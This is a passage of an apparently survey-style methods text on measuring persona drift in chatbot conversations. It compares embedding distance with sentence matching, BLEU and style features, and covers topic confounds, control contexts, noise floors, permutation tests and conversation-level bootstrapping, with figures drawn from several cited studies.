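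In one pair, both answers explain what a linear graph is in mathematics, a row of points joined in a single line. The first gives a correct definition, with long sections on properties and applications. The second is much shorter and wrongly gives every point two neighbours, which describes a ring and contradicts the answer's own example. The embedding similarity was 0.852, but the average ratings were 3 for meaning, 1 for form and 2 overall. In a drift study, the corresponding distance of 0.148 could easily be mistaken for stability.

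The table shows how well several measures matched the ratings over all 90 pairs. The figures are rank correlations, so 1 would mean that the measure and the ratings put the pairs in the same order.

| Measure of similarity | Meaning | Form | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of whole answers | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.400 |
| Sentence matching | 0.606 | 0.263 | 0.593 |
| BLEU | 0.538 | 0.325 | 0.608 |
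| ROUGE-L | 0.525 | 0.260 | 0.581 |
| Mix of punctuation marks | 0.485 | 0.309 | 0.547 |
| Length | 0.217 | 0.412 | 0.196 |
| List use (both answers or neither) | 0.161 | 0.590 | 0.205 |

Embedding similarity correlated moderately with human ratings of meaning, but its correlation with ratings of form was not statistically significant. List use was the best predictor of the form ratings, yet it correlated only 0.139 with embedding similarity across the 500 pairs from which the 90 rated pairs were drawn. With two other embedding models, the correlation was lower, at 0.057 and 0.065. A persona could therefore switch from terse prose to bulleted lists, which any reader would notice, with little effect on the embedding distance.

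Form also affected the overall ratings, though less than meaning did. The overall ratings had a correlation of 0.714 with meaning when form was held constant, and 0.326 with form when meaning was held constant. Qiu and colleagues also made three pairs of answers with little content in common but the same headings, bullet points, bold type and stock phrases. Raters scored these pairs lower on meaning than ordinary pairs with low embedding similarity, but equal or slightly higher overall. Three pairs are too few to prove much, but someone who gives a single similarity score may overlook a change of content when the layout stays the same.

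### How far to trust the correlations

The raters agreed much more about form than about meaning. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.606 for form and 0.329 for meaning. The raters probably had different ideas of what counts as the same meaning. Carelessness is an unlikely reason, because when raters saw a pair a second time, they never changed a score by more than one point.

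This disagreement limits how strongly any measure can correlate with the ratings. Two raters' scores for meaning correlated at 0.445 on average. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three raters therefore has a reliability of about 0.71. Even a perfect measure of meaning would correlate with that average at only about 0.84, the square root of 0.71. Embeddings correlated at 0.417, about half of that. Noisy ratings can't explain the weak correlation with form, because the form ratings were more reliable than the meaning ratings.

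The advantage of sentence matching is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval for meaning is 0.462 to 0.722, which overlaps the interval of 0.220 to 0.586 for whole-answer embeddings. Part of the advantage may also come from cleaner text, because Qiu and colleagues removed markup, code and tables before matching sentences but embedded whole answers with all their formatting.

The result for lists also depends on the sample. The researchers deliberately varied the layout, which gave list use more chance to matter. List use would predict nothing for a lighthouse keeper persona that never uses lists.

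### Why one vector can hide a difference

Sentence matching works like BERTScore, but it compares embeddings of whole sentences instead of tokens. For each sentence in the first answer, the program finds the highest cosine similarity with any sentence in the second, and P is the average of these values. R is the same average with the two answers swapped. The score combines P and R with the F1 formula.

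In an invented example with two dimensions, the first stands for walking and the second for phones. The keeper's early answer has one sentence about walking the shore, at (1, 0), and one about leaving the phone in a drawer, at (0, 1). The late answer is "Try a walking app on your phone. It can count your steps too." Each sentence mixes the two subjects equally, so both are at (0.71, 0.71).

If we average the sentence vectors in each answer, the early answer is at (0.5, 0.5) and the late one at (0.71, 0.71). These point in the same direction, so the cosine distance is 0, even though the keeper has gone from putting the phone away to recommending an app. Sentence matching detects the change because the best match for every sentence has a cosine of only 0.71, so P, R and the final score are all 0.71.

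Real embedding models fit a whole answer into one vector, which favours its general subject over its separate points, even though they do not simply average its sentences. Sentence matching ignores sentence order and, like other uses of embeddings, can miss a reversed meaning.

BLEU also compares small pieces of text, which may be why it did well here. Two chatbots that answer a question with the same four-word phrases have probably made the same point.

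### Reading the size of a distance

Qiu and colleagues then applied their measures to answers from 18 models to 279 questions, with at least 30 answers per model to each question. They calculated the average distance between two answers to the same question, both from one model and from different models. For comparison, they did the same for random pairs from all the questions and models.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
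|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of whole answers | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Stock opening phrase | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

A BLEU distance of 0.837 is normal for two answers from the same model to the same question. An embedding distance of that size would mean that the texts were almost unrelated. To put the measures on a common scale, Qiu and colleagues calculate

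N = (random distance − different-model distance) / (random distance − same-model distance)

N is 1 if answers from different models are as close as repeated answers from one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings,

N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794 ≈ 0.906

The published value is 0.905, presumably because it comes from unrounded distances. For BLEU, the same calculation gives 0.053 / 0.155, or 0.34.

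Changing the model adds 0.075 to the embedding distance, which is 9% of the range between same-model and random pairs. It adds 0.102 to the BLEU distance, which is 66% of the corresponding BLEU range. Raw distances from different measures are therefore not directly comparable.

N also has limits. The model uses stock openings such as "Great question!" largely regardless of the question, so random pairs aren't a true upper limit for that measure. Qiu and colleagues use N only to rank the measures and report the raw distances beside it.

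*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) also points out that random pairs set a baseline that is very easy to exceed. In its data, answers to different questions had a median cosine similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. When a drift study repeats a probe, a similarity of 0.75 may therefore show little beyond the fact that both answers address the same question.

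The choice of measure can reverse a trend. Qiu and colleagues compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. The families appeared to converge by embedding distance, which fell by 10.0%, but to diverge by sentence-matching distance, which rose by 9.6%. The same could happen with early and late answers in a conversation, so a trend in embedding distance alone is weak evidence about the details of what a persona says.

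### When two measures agree

If an embedding and a simple text comparison agree, the result is less likely to be a quirk of the embedding model. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 23 models and 390 questions in 13 languages. Each model answered each question 50 times, and about three people also answered it. For each of the 299 combinations of model and language, Davey and colleagues calculated how much more similar the model's answers were to one another than the people's answers were.

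The average gap was 0.200 with embeddings and 0.141 with the Jaccard similarity of character 4-grams. The gap had the same direction with both measures in 97.7% of combinations. A high match is expected because the gap was nearly always positive. With another embedding model, it was positive in 285 of the 299 combinations. The match in direction therefore doesn't show that both measures give large gaps for the same combinations.

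The rank correlation of 0.71 between the two sets of gaps is more informative and shows substantial but imperfect agreement. The measures did not rank the languages very similarly: without Basque, which always had the smallest gap, the correlation was only 0.38 and not statistically significant, while agreement between different embedding models was 0.76 to 0.85. In a drift study, agreement between two such measures can support the claim that answers changed, but the ranking of personas by drift may depend on the measure.

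Nonsense can also look like variety on both measures. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text in Japanese and Basque, which lowered the similarity of their answers. A large distance late in a conversation may likewise mean that the model has started producing garbled text, so it helps to read the answers with the highest scores.

Embeddings and character counts may agree partly because embeddings respond to the characters in a text. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, studied this with numbers and units, where the correct distances are known. In both models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters".

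They then compared 50 random decimals and 50 random whole numbers. For 19 of 24 embedding models, similarity correlated more strongly with the numbers' characters or tokens than with their values. The difference was small for some models, such as all-mpnet-base-v2 (0.277 for characters and 0.261 for values), but larger for Google's EmbeddingGemma (0.516 and 0.033).

Opitz and Michail trained a regression to reweight the dimensions of the embeddings, but this raised the average correlation with the true distances only from 0.33 to 0.36 on new measurements.

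Isolated measurements are very different from dialogue, so we can't tell from these figures how strongly surface wording affects a persona's score. They are still a reason to check important numbers directly. If a cautious medical assistant first recommends 2.5 milligrams and later 7.5, the embedding distance might hardly change.

### Similar answers and faithful ones

The raters in Qiu and colleagues' study judged whether two answers were alike. Word overlap is a poor measure of whether a reply suits a particular person. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* reports that F1, BLEU and ROUGE-L diverge from human judgements of dialogue and fail to capture persona consistency. This is compatible with BLEU's 0.538 for meaning, because two quite different replies can both be in character.

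A judge model can match human ratings more closely if it is given enough information about the person. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Behavior*, had models reply to social media comments as real financial influencers from Taiwan. They gave a judge model the influencer's real reply and examples of their habits, and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.561.

In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated answers from ten chatbots against expert reference answers, and automated similarity explained less than 2% of the variation in their ratings. This evidence is weaker because the raters had collected the chatbots' answers themselves and may have recognised some of them. Despite its title, the study measures distance from an expert's answer in a fresh chat, not change during a conversation.

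None of these studies had people rate a persona early and late in the same conversation. Konnelly and colleagues had people compare simulated customers, but only to choose between two ways of writing the persona prompt. The correlations above therefore cannot show at what score a reader would notice persona drift.

A researcher could test directly what the scores track by showing raters the persona description and two answers to the same probe, one early and one late, in random order. The raters would judge separately whether the meaning had changed, whether the manner had changed and whether each answer was in character. The researcher could then check which scores predicted each judgement.

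### Reporting content and form separately

A drift study should report at least one score for content and one for form. Sentence matching is a reasonable choice for content, and adding whole-answer embeddings allows comparison with earlier work. The best choice for form is to directly measure features that matter to the persona, such as exclamation marks, sentence length or lists. A style embedding does not cleanly separate form from content, since StyleDistance correlated 0.509 with the form ratings but also 0.415 with the meaning ratings.

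Averaging the content and form distances would hide what changed. Suppose one lighthouse keeper has a content distance of 0.30 and a form distance of 0.04, and another has the reverse. Both average 0.17. The first might have lost the suspicion of gadgets and now recommend a smartwatch in the same gruff voice, while the second might have lost the gruffness and now give the old advice about the shore in cheerful bullet points. A developer would need to fix a different problem in each.

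## Separating drift from a change of topic

A persona's distance from the reference answers can rise because the conversation has changed subject, even if the persona has stayed the same. Suppose a user asks the lighthouse keeper how to make fish stew, and the keeper answers, "Gut the fish first. And put that timer away, you've got a nose." The user then mentions that the stew is for a brother's wake, and they start talking about the funeral. The keeper says, "Sit with him a while. Leave the phone outside. He'd not want it ringing." Both replies are gruff and suspicious of gadgets, so most readers would call the persona intact.

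The table gives each reply an invented vector with four dimensions, and its cosine distance from the first reply.

| Reply | Cooking | Grief | Gruffness | Cheerfulness | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper on fish stew | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeper on food for the wake | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Keeper on the funeral | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Cheerful assistant on fish stew | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

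The keeper's gruffness stays at 0.6 throughout, yet the distance rises to 0.64. The reply in the last row is in the voice of a cheerful assistant, with none of the keeper's persona, but it is still about stew, so its distance is only 0.36. A researcher who treated any distance above 0.5 as drift would flag a reply that is still in character and miss the one that isn't.

Real embeddings don't have such tidy dimensions, but topic often affects them more than style does. In a survey of authorship research, Haining Wang describes a comparison of 12 embedding models by Icard and colleagues (2025). For French texts, a change of topic moved the vectors more than a change of style did in nine of the models, and the pattern was clearer in English.

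A change of manner can also be consistent with the persona. Even a gruff person may soften towards someone in mourning, so the researcher should decide before scoring whether such softening counts as drift.

### Style also follows the subject

Function words and punctuation seem less likely to vary with topic, but Wang argues that no stylistic feature is inherently independent of it. A feature's independence also depends on how researchers encode and compare it, and on which texts they test.

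Mikros and Argiri (2007), for example, studied newspaper articles by two Greek authors who both wrote about culture and politics. Topic significantly affected four of ten frequent function words and reversed which author wrote the longer sentences. Similarly, a keeper persona might use shorter sentences than the default assistant in a recipe but longer ones in a conversation about grief.

Some style measures vary with the author but little with the topic. When Mikros and Argiri kept only 22 topic-neutral measures, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two topics apart fell from 79.5% to 49%, about chance. It still identified the author 93% of the time, down from 96% with the full set.

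When a conversation moves from cooking to grief, it also moves from instructions to personal talk, and that change can matter more than the change of subject. Wang cites a study of weblogs in which diary entries used more first-person forms, while entries about outside material used more third-person forms. Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues (2009) had 21 students write in six genres on six topics. Their program identified who wrote a text 94% of the time when the topic was new, but only 82% of the time when the genre was new. Early and late replies should therefore match in the kind of conversation as well as the subject.

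Character n-grams can fail badly when the material changes. Bischoff and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to recognise authors of fan fiction, which borrows the worlds of existing books or films. They then tested the classifiers on stories by the same authors, each set in a world that the author had not used in the training texts. With character trigrams, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for a naive Bayes classifier and from 98.9% to 67.4% for a support vector machine. Fictional worlds can differ in sub-genre as well as subject, so topic may not explain the whole fall.

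Punctuation is a better choice when the topic changes. Sapkota and colleagues (2015) divided character trigrams into ten types and found that those with punctuation in the middle worked best for identifying authors across topics. The same type was the worst of the ten in a single-domain collection, so a feature that ranks low in an ordinary authorship test may still be useful for measuring drift.

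A test labelled "cross-topic" may still contain topic clues. On one such benchmark, Sawatphol and colleagues (2024) found that content words alone could separate same-author from different-author pairs with an AUC of 0.95. Some training and test texts were also very similar in topic. The 0.95 AUC makes the label hard to trust, but it does not prove that other programs had relied on topic, because content words also reflect a writer's preferences, such as "contraption" for "gadget".

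A drift study can use this check by scoring the content words alone. If they show the same rise in distance as the style score, a change of topic could explain both.

Learned style embeddings can also mistake a change of topic for a change of style. Wang cites a model that Wegmann and colleagues trained on Reddit posts without controlling for topic. Its AUC was 0.79 when the posts by different authors could come from any conversation, but only 0.58 when they came from the same one.

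### Keeping the topic constant

The most direct remedy is to ask the same question, or probe, at different points in the conversation, each time in a copy that is later discarded, so that the researcher compares answers on the same topic, such as a free Sunday. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the model has to process the whole history for every answer. For one model and one session, Ding and colleagues needed 600 answers, because they asked 25 probes at 12 points, after both the real session and a control text.

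The conversation's topic can still affect the answer. After talking about the funeral, the keeper might suggest spending Sunday at the graveside. In ContextEcho, a model asked to name its favourite programming language began, "Given the extensive context of what we're working on", and chose Python for reasons that came from the session.

To limit this, Ding and colleagues tell the model to set the coding task aside for one unrelated question, but this instruction also affects the answers. On their scale from 0 to 3, where 3 is fully like the default assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.66 with the instruction and 0.92 without it. The difference between the real session and the control text remained when they removed the instruction, so the instruction had not created the drift. The wording should still be the same at every checkpoint.

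A researcher who has only a transcript can compare replies on the same topic. Suppose two early replies about cooking are 0.20 apart, and an early and a late reply about cooking are 0.22 apart. These distances show little sign of drift, however far away the funeral replies are. But many conversations never return to an earlier subject, which leaves few pairs to compare. Replies that share a broad label such as "cooking" can also differ in topic, as when one is about gutting fish and another is about remembering a brother's favourite dish.

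Collecting references on several topics also helps. Sapkota and colleagues (2014) trained authorship classifiers on either one topic or several, with the same amount of text, and tested them on a new topic. In one genre, training on several topics raised the accuracy of classifiers using character n-grams from 18.8% to 26.4%. But varied references differ more from one another, so a small drift is harder to detect.

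Content masking removes the words that show what a text is about. One version replaces each content word with its part of speech, so "Leave the phone in a drawer" becomes "VERB the NOUN in a NOUN". This removes the difference in vocabulary between a text about stew and one about funerals, but it also removes the word "phone", and with it any sign that the keeper distrusts gadgets.

Masking, which replaces certain words with placeholders, improved methods based on simple counts in some of the authorship studies that Wang reviews. Masking the rarer words raised accuracy from 66.2% to 75.1% on newspaper articles with a change of topic, and masking only proper nouns raised it from 70.4% to 80.3% in another study. But masking all common nouns in a single-domain collection lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 50.5%, and fixed masks made learned embeddings worse in several studies. Wang considers proper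 nouns the safest words to remove. With a learned style embedding, it is probably better to leave the text unmasked and control the topic in another way.

### A hidden bias in crossed scenarios

Researchers who generate their own conversations can put every persona through the same scenarios. This multiplies the number of conversations, and set tasks may prevent the wandering that an open conversation allows. The conversation partner should also stay the same, because changing the partner in SPASM made the same persona's conversations much less alike.

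Konnelly and colleagues used this design for their eight simulated customers. They argue that topic cancels out of their AUC because all the personas go through the same scenarios. The shared scenarios balance topic across conversations, but the AUC compares pairs of conversations, and topic is not balanced across the pairs. The calculation below is not in their paper, but it follows from the design.

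For each combination of simulator, customer-service agent and prompt version, eight personas went through five scenarios once, making 40 conversations. Ten simulators, five agents and two versions give 4,000 conversations. An extra test of one simulator would add 200, so this reading is consistent with the 4,103 usable conversations in the paper. If no conversation failed, each set of 40 gives 780 pairs of conversations.

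| Pairs | Total | Pairs that share a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Same persona | 80 | 0 |
| Different personas | 700 | 140 (20%) |

No persona repeats a scenario, so conversations that share one come from different personas. Their task and customer details, such as a name, are the same, which makes more of their character sequences match.

Suppose the personas have no effect on the text, and sharing a scenario always makes a pair more similar. In 80% of comparisons, neither pair shares a scenario, so the same-persona pair is more similar half the time. In the other 20%, the different-persona pair shares a scenario and always wins. This gives

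AUC = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40

With no persona signal, the expected AUC is therefore between 0.40 and 0.50, depending on how strongly the scenario shapes the text. The two lowest values in Konnelly and colleagues' results, 0.403 for Gemma and 0.408 for a Gemini model, are close to the bottom of this range. Their breakdown by persona also fits this explanation. With the feature-level prompts, a persona's conversations were less similar to one another than to those of other personas, for all eight personas in all four Gemini and Gemma set-ups. If the only problem were that the personas didn't show in the text, some of these 32 differences should have been slightly positive.

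Shuffling the persona labels, as Konnelly and colleagues did, does not reveal the bias. After the shuffle, two conversations with the same label can share a scenario, and on average they do so as often as any other two. The AUC therefore returns to 0.5 even though the original comparison is biased. Shuffling the labels only within each scenario would show the true baseline. It would be simpler to leave out the 140 pairs that share a scenario and compare the 80 same-persona pairs with the remaining 560.

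The bias affects both versions of the prompts, so it is unlikely to explain the large gains from the feature levels. It probably makes the personas look less distinct than they are. Claude Opus 5's AUC of 0.670 could correspond to as much as 0.84 (0.670 / 0.8) among pairs with different scenarios, but only if a shared scenario always outweighed a shared persona.

### Comparing real sessions with control contexts

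Nobody can rerun a real coding session on another subject while keeping everything else the same, so in ContextEcho, Ding and colleagues compare real sessions with matched control contexts. Their 29 donors supplied 57 sessions, 32 from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and 25 from OpenAI's Codex CLI. Most sessions were software projects, but eight were research or manuscript writing. They used one long session to compare 23 models and the full set mainly to study Claude Sonnet 5.

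The main control is meaningless filler in the style of "Lorem ipsum", with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns as the real context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges each answer without knowing which context came before it. The result is

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

The table shows scores for four of the 23 models, averaged over 12 points in the long session. The scores come from five probes about the model as a programmer, such as one about whether it ever gets tired of helping with bugs.

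| Model | After filler | After the session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Opus 4.1 scored as low after the filler control as it did after the session, so the session's content does not explain the low score. Without the control, Opus 4.1 would have seemed to drift the most. Its score was also so low that it had little room to fall further.

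All 23 models received the record of a session in which Claude wrote the assistant's replies. For most of them, the test therefore shows how they respond to another model's history, not how they would drift in their own sessions.

Filler has no subject, so it controls for length and turn structure but not for topic. Two other results make it unlikely that talking about programming alone caused the shift. First, when Ding and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 on two further sessions, its gap was 0.37 for manuscript writing and 0.62 for other document work, compared with 0.63 in the coding session. Second, in six models that drifted, questions about the relationship with the user, such as "Are we friends?", had an average gap of 0.63, about the same as the 0.61 for questions about programming. Questions such as "What is your name?" had a gap of only 0.09.

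Ding and colleagues also used factual probes, such as asking for the capital of France, as negative controls. The answers should not change if only the persona drifts. The gap was zero for 21 of 22 models, and missing output explains the exception. This rules out a general breakdown, such as garbled answers after a long session. It is weak evidence against a topic effect, because each question has one short answer that a change of topic could hardly alter.

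For a prompted persona, running the no-persona model through the same conversation is a more demanding control. If its answers to the probe move by 0.25 and the keeper's by 0.28, the topic could explain most of the keeper's change. If the keeper's move by 0.60, that explanation is much less likely.

### A quick shift that other sessions also cause

Ding and colleagues compared the real context with several alternatives, using the full set of sessions. The table shows how much Sonnet 5's average score after each alternative differed from its score after the real session.

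| Alternative context | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| None (a fresh chat) | 0.684 |
| Lorem ipsum | 0.200 |
| A shuffled real session | 0.018 |
| An unrelated real session | 0.013 |

A researcher who compared the answers only with those from a fresh chat would report a change more than three times as large as one who compared them with Lorem ipsum. The last two differences are statistically indistinguishable from zero, so an unrelated session shifted the answers about as much as the actual one. The shift therefore seems to come from real work with a coding agent in general, so it is not evidence that the events of a particular session gradually weakened the persona. It still matters to users, who may get answers in a different manner than in a fresh chat.

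The timing supports this reading, because the gap was there from the first checkpoint and, on average, was slightly smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. Ding and colleagues measured the early steps of the long session more closely. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step, while Sonnet 4.6's gap grew from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift in the first 1,500 steps. Compaction, in which the agent condenses its earlier history to save space, had little effect, with the gap changing by an average of −0.03 over 169 compactions.

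### What the judges and the style profile add

Whether Sonnet 5 drifted at all depends on which model judges the answers. With Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the average gap over all 57 sessions was 0.165. Ding and colleagues also used four other judges, and the lowest average was −0.116, which would mean that Sonnet 5 had become slightly *more* like the default assistant. The consensus of all five judges was 0.037, about 1% of the scale.

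The judges agreed better about which models drifted more. All of them found larger gaps for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. These scores are therefore safer for comparing models than for stating how far one model has drifted.

The six-feature style profile is a check that needs no judge. It consists of

- hedging phrases per 100 characters, such as "as an AI";
- expressive phrases per 100 characters, such as "I love";
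- whether the response commits to something from a fixed list, such as Python or chess, with an expressive phrase and no hedge;
- the number of em dashes;
- the number of paragraph breaks;
- the logarithm of the response's length.

Ding and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the combination of these features that varied most across 600 responses. This combination accounted for 35% of the variation, and responses with high values on it were more likely to get low scores from the judge.

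The agreement between the profile and the judge confirms that the wording changed, but it is weaker support for the judge's scores than it seems. The judge gives low scores to personal claims without hedging, and the profile counts personal phrases and hedges. Because both measures depend on the same phrases, they should agree even if both miss other parts of the persona.

Ding and colleagues also ran a format test that does not rely on judges. They asked for a single terminal command with no introduction and measured the length of the reply. Sonnet 4.6's replies were typically 6.8 times as long after the real session as after filler. This shows that the session changed the model's behaviour, though a long reply is not in itself a change of persona.

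Tests of a remedy also need controls. Before the probes, Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange that reminded the model it is an AI without aesthetic preferences and showed it an example of a terse reply. Sonnet 5's average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91. A similar exchange about unit conversions, which didn't mention the persona, raised it to 2.00, so about a third of the improvement did not depend on the content of the reminder. The rest is unsurprising, since the reminder nearly tells the model how to answer questions about its preferences.

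### When the control text causes the change

A control text can itself affect the answers. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) studied Ada, an agent based on Claude Sonnet with a 4,200-token description of its identity. Tanner asked three probes 50 times each and recorded the first ten tokens of every answer. Tanner measured the distance between two probes as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each opening occurs. This distance is 0 if both probes get the same openings equally often, and √(ln 2), or about 0.833, if they share no openings.

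With a short context, all three distances were at this maximum. Tanner then lengthened the context by repeating a passage of neutral bureaucratic prose. At about 143,000 tokens, two of the distances had fallen to 0.793 and 0.804. At about 259,000 tokens, all three were below the maximum. The long context seemed to be making Ada's answers less distinct.

When Tanner used varied bureaucratic text instead, all the distances stayed at the maximum through 150,000 tokens. Tanner therefore concluded that the repetition had caused the apparent drift and revised the paper accordingly.

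This is convincing for the 143,000-token condition, but the varied text never reached 259,000 tokens. The second result doesn't show that Ada was stable. The distances started at the maximum, so they could only fall, and the same model without Ada's description had exactly the same distances. Ada could have turned into the default assistant without changing the score. The study also covers only one agent on one model.

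Lorem ipsum is also unusual input for a model and may have its own effects, so a drift study should include a second control, such as a varied conversation on an unrelated subject, and report the results for both controls.

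## Text length, imitation of the user and random variation

Even with a good control text, a model rarely answers the same probe twice in the same words. If the lighthouse keeper gets the Sunday question in two fresh chats, the answers will usually be some distance apart, even though the persona has had no chance to drift. A late answer is evidence of drift only if it is further from the reference answers than they are from one another.

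### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the average distance between responses that differ only because of random sampling. To find it, a researcher collects reference answers to the same probe from fresh sessions, calculates the distance between every pair, and averages the results. The spread of these distances shows how far apart two answers can be without drift. Each probe needs its own noise floor, because answers to a question about the keeper's name have less room to vary than answers to one about a free Sunday.

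Setting the temperature to 0 lowers the noise floor but doesn't remove it. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt to two small models 20 or 30 times and calculated the average Jaccard similarity between the answers.

| Prompts and temperature | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Identical prompts, temperature 0 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
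| Slightly reworded prompts, temperature 0 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Identical prompts, temperature 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Replacing a few words with synonyms changed the answers much more than repeating the prompt did. A long conversation before the probe is a far bigger change of input than a synonym. A noise floor measured from exact repeats at temperature 0 is therefore probably too low, so harmless changes in wording would count as drift.

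One solution is to include variation caused by changes that shouldn't matter in the noise floor. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) does this by testing whether answers differ by more than irrelevant rewordings of the question can explain. A drift study could collect some reference answers with a reworded probe, or after a few lines of unrelated text, and report this wider noise floor beside the strict one.

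It also helps to check that the metric responds to a change known to be large. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), which studies how stored information about a user affects a model's reasoning, tests its metric on both trivial and large changes. Adding filler, blank space or punctuation before a question should change almost nothing, while adding a major life event should change a lot. For the keeper, the same model's answers without the persona can serve as the large change. If the metric hardly separates those from the keeper's answers, a small distance late in the conversation is weak evidence that the persona has lasted.

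### Testing the difference

Suppose five reference answers are 0.10 apart on average, and five late answers are on average 0.14 from the references. The excess of 0.04 might be luck. A permutation test mixes the ten answers, divides them at random into two groups of five, and calculates the excess again. After a few thousand shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffles with an excess of at least 0.04) / (1 + number of shuffles)

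A small p means that random grouping rarely produces such a large excess.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use a test of this kind to check whether changing the prompt changes a model's answers. They compare whole distributions of similarities instead of averages. They also explain why the test must shuffle the answers rather than the distances. With ten answers, for example, each answer is part of nine of the 45 pairwise distances, so a single odd answer raises all nine.

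The number of answers limits how small p can be. With three reference answers and three late answers, there are only 20 ways to divide the six into two groups of three, so p can hardly fall below 0.05. With five of each, there are 252 ways to divide them, and the minimum p is about 0.004.

Five answers on each side may still be too few if a study runs many tests. Testing 25 probes at 12 points, as many as Ding and colleagues used, would mean 300 tests, and about 15 would fall below 0.05 by chance. Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00017. A test with five answers on each side can't produce a p-value that low. It is more practical to average over the probes and test one late checkpoint, chosen in advance.

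A persona may have changed even when a test finds no significant difference. Rauba and colleagues put a healthcare question to nine models, with and without an instruction to act in a certain role. Four of the roles had nothing to do with medicine: a comedian, a child, a robot from the future and a reviewer for an AI conference. Only 11 of the 36 combinations of a model with one of these roles differed significantly from the ordinary answers. GPT-4's answers differed significantly when it was told to act as a comedian, but not as a child. A test that can miss the effect of an explicit instruction to play a child could also miss a gruff persona becoming somewhat less gruff. Rauba and colleagues also found changes harder to detect in longer contexts, which are the ones that matter for studying drift.

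An excess can also come from late answers that are more varied, with no shift in any direction. The following calculation separates the two:

shift = 2 × (late to reference) − (reference to reference) − (late to late)

With cosine distances, this formula estimates the squared distance between the two groups' average vectors. If the late answers in the example are 0.10 apart, the shift is 0.28 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.08. If they are 0.18 apart, the shift is 0, which means the keeper's answers have become more varied around the same average. Liu and Shu (2026) use the same formula in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* to measure the distance between left- and right-leaning Reddit users.

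### Resampling conversations

A study of many conversations also has to show that its average would hold in new ones. The usual method is a bootstrap, which draws thousands of random samples from the data, allowing the same conversation to appear more than once in a sample, and calculates the average of each. The middle 95% of these averages form the 95% confidence interval.

The bootstrap should draw whole conversations, because turns from the same conversation are not independent. For example, if nine of ten 50-turn conversations show no drift and every turn in the tenth is 0.40 above the noise floor, the average is 0.04. If the bootstrap draws 500 single turns, about 50 come from the tenth conversation every time, and the interval is roughly 0.03 to 0.05. If it draws ten whole conversations, 35% of samples leave out the tenth (0.9¹⁰), and the interval runs from 0 to 0.12. The wider interval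 is the right one because a single drifting conversation is weak evidence of how common drift is.

In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) used 202 conversations between people and chatbots to test 113 associations between scores for single turns and labels such as "manipulative". When Schessl treated the turns as independent, 65 associations were significant. After a correction that included resampling whole conversations, 35 of these were still significant, a drop of 46%. Correcting only for the similarity of neighbouring turns would have removed none of the 65, so the drop probably has more to do with differences between whole conversations.

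The 46% failure rate is not a general one, because one of the four users supplied 79% of the data. On three public dialogue collections, 0% to 5.3% of findings failed. On a set of counselling sessions, drawing whole sessions typically made the intervals 1.7 times as wide. The correction takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason to leave it out.

Permutation tests should keep the same grouping. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) measures how similar AI drafts are in style to their editors' own writing, before and after editing, and tests the difference by shuffling the similarity scores 10,000 times. In a drift study, the early and late scores from one conversation are paired, so a shuffle should swap them only within that conversation.

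### A scaled drift score

The excess over the noise floor still depends on the embedding model. Dividing it by the distance to a different persona puts it on a more readable scale:

scaled drift = (late distance − noise floor) / (distance to another persona − noise floor)

With a late distance of 0.14, a noise floor of 0.10 and a distance of 0.50 to another persona,

scaled drift = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10

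These three numbers are invented for illustration, although 0.10 is about what Qiu and colleagues found between two answers by one model to the same question. A score of 0 means that the late answers are no further from the references than random variation would put them, and a score of 1 means that they are as far away as another character's answers. A score of 0.10 does not mean that the model has lost a tenth of its persona, because equal steps in distance need not correspond to equal changes in character.

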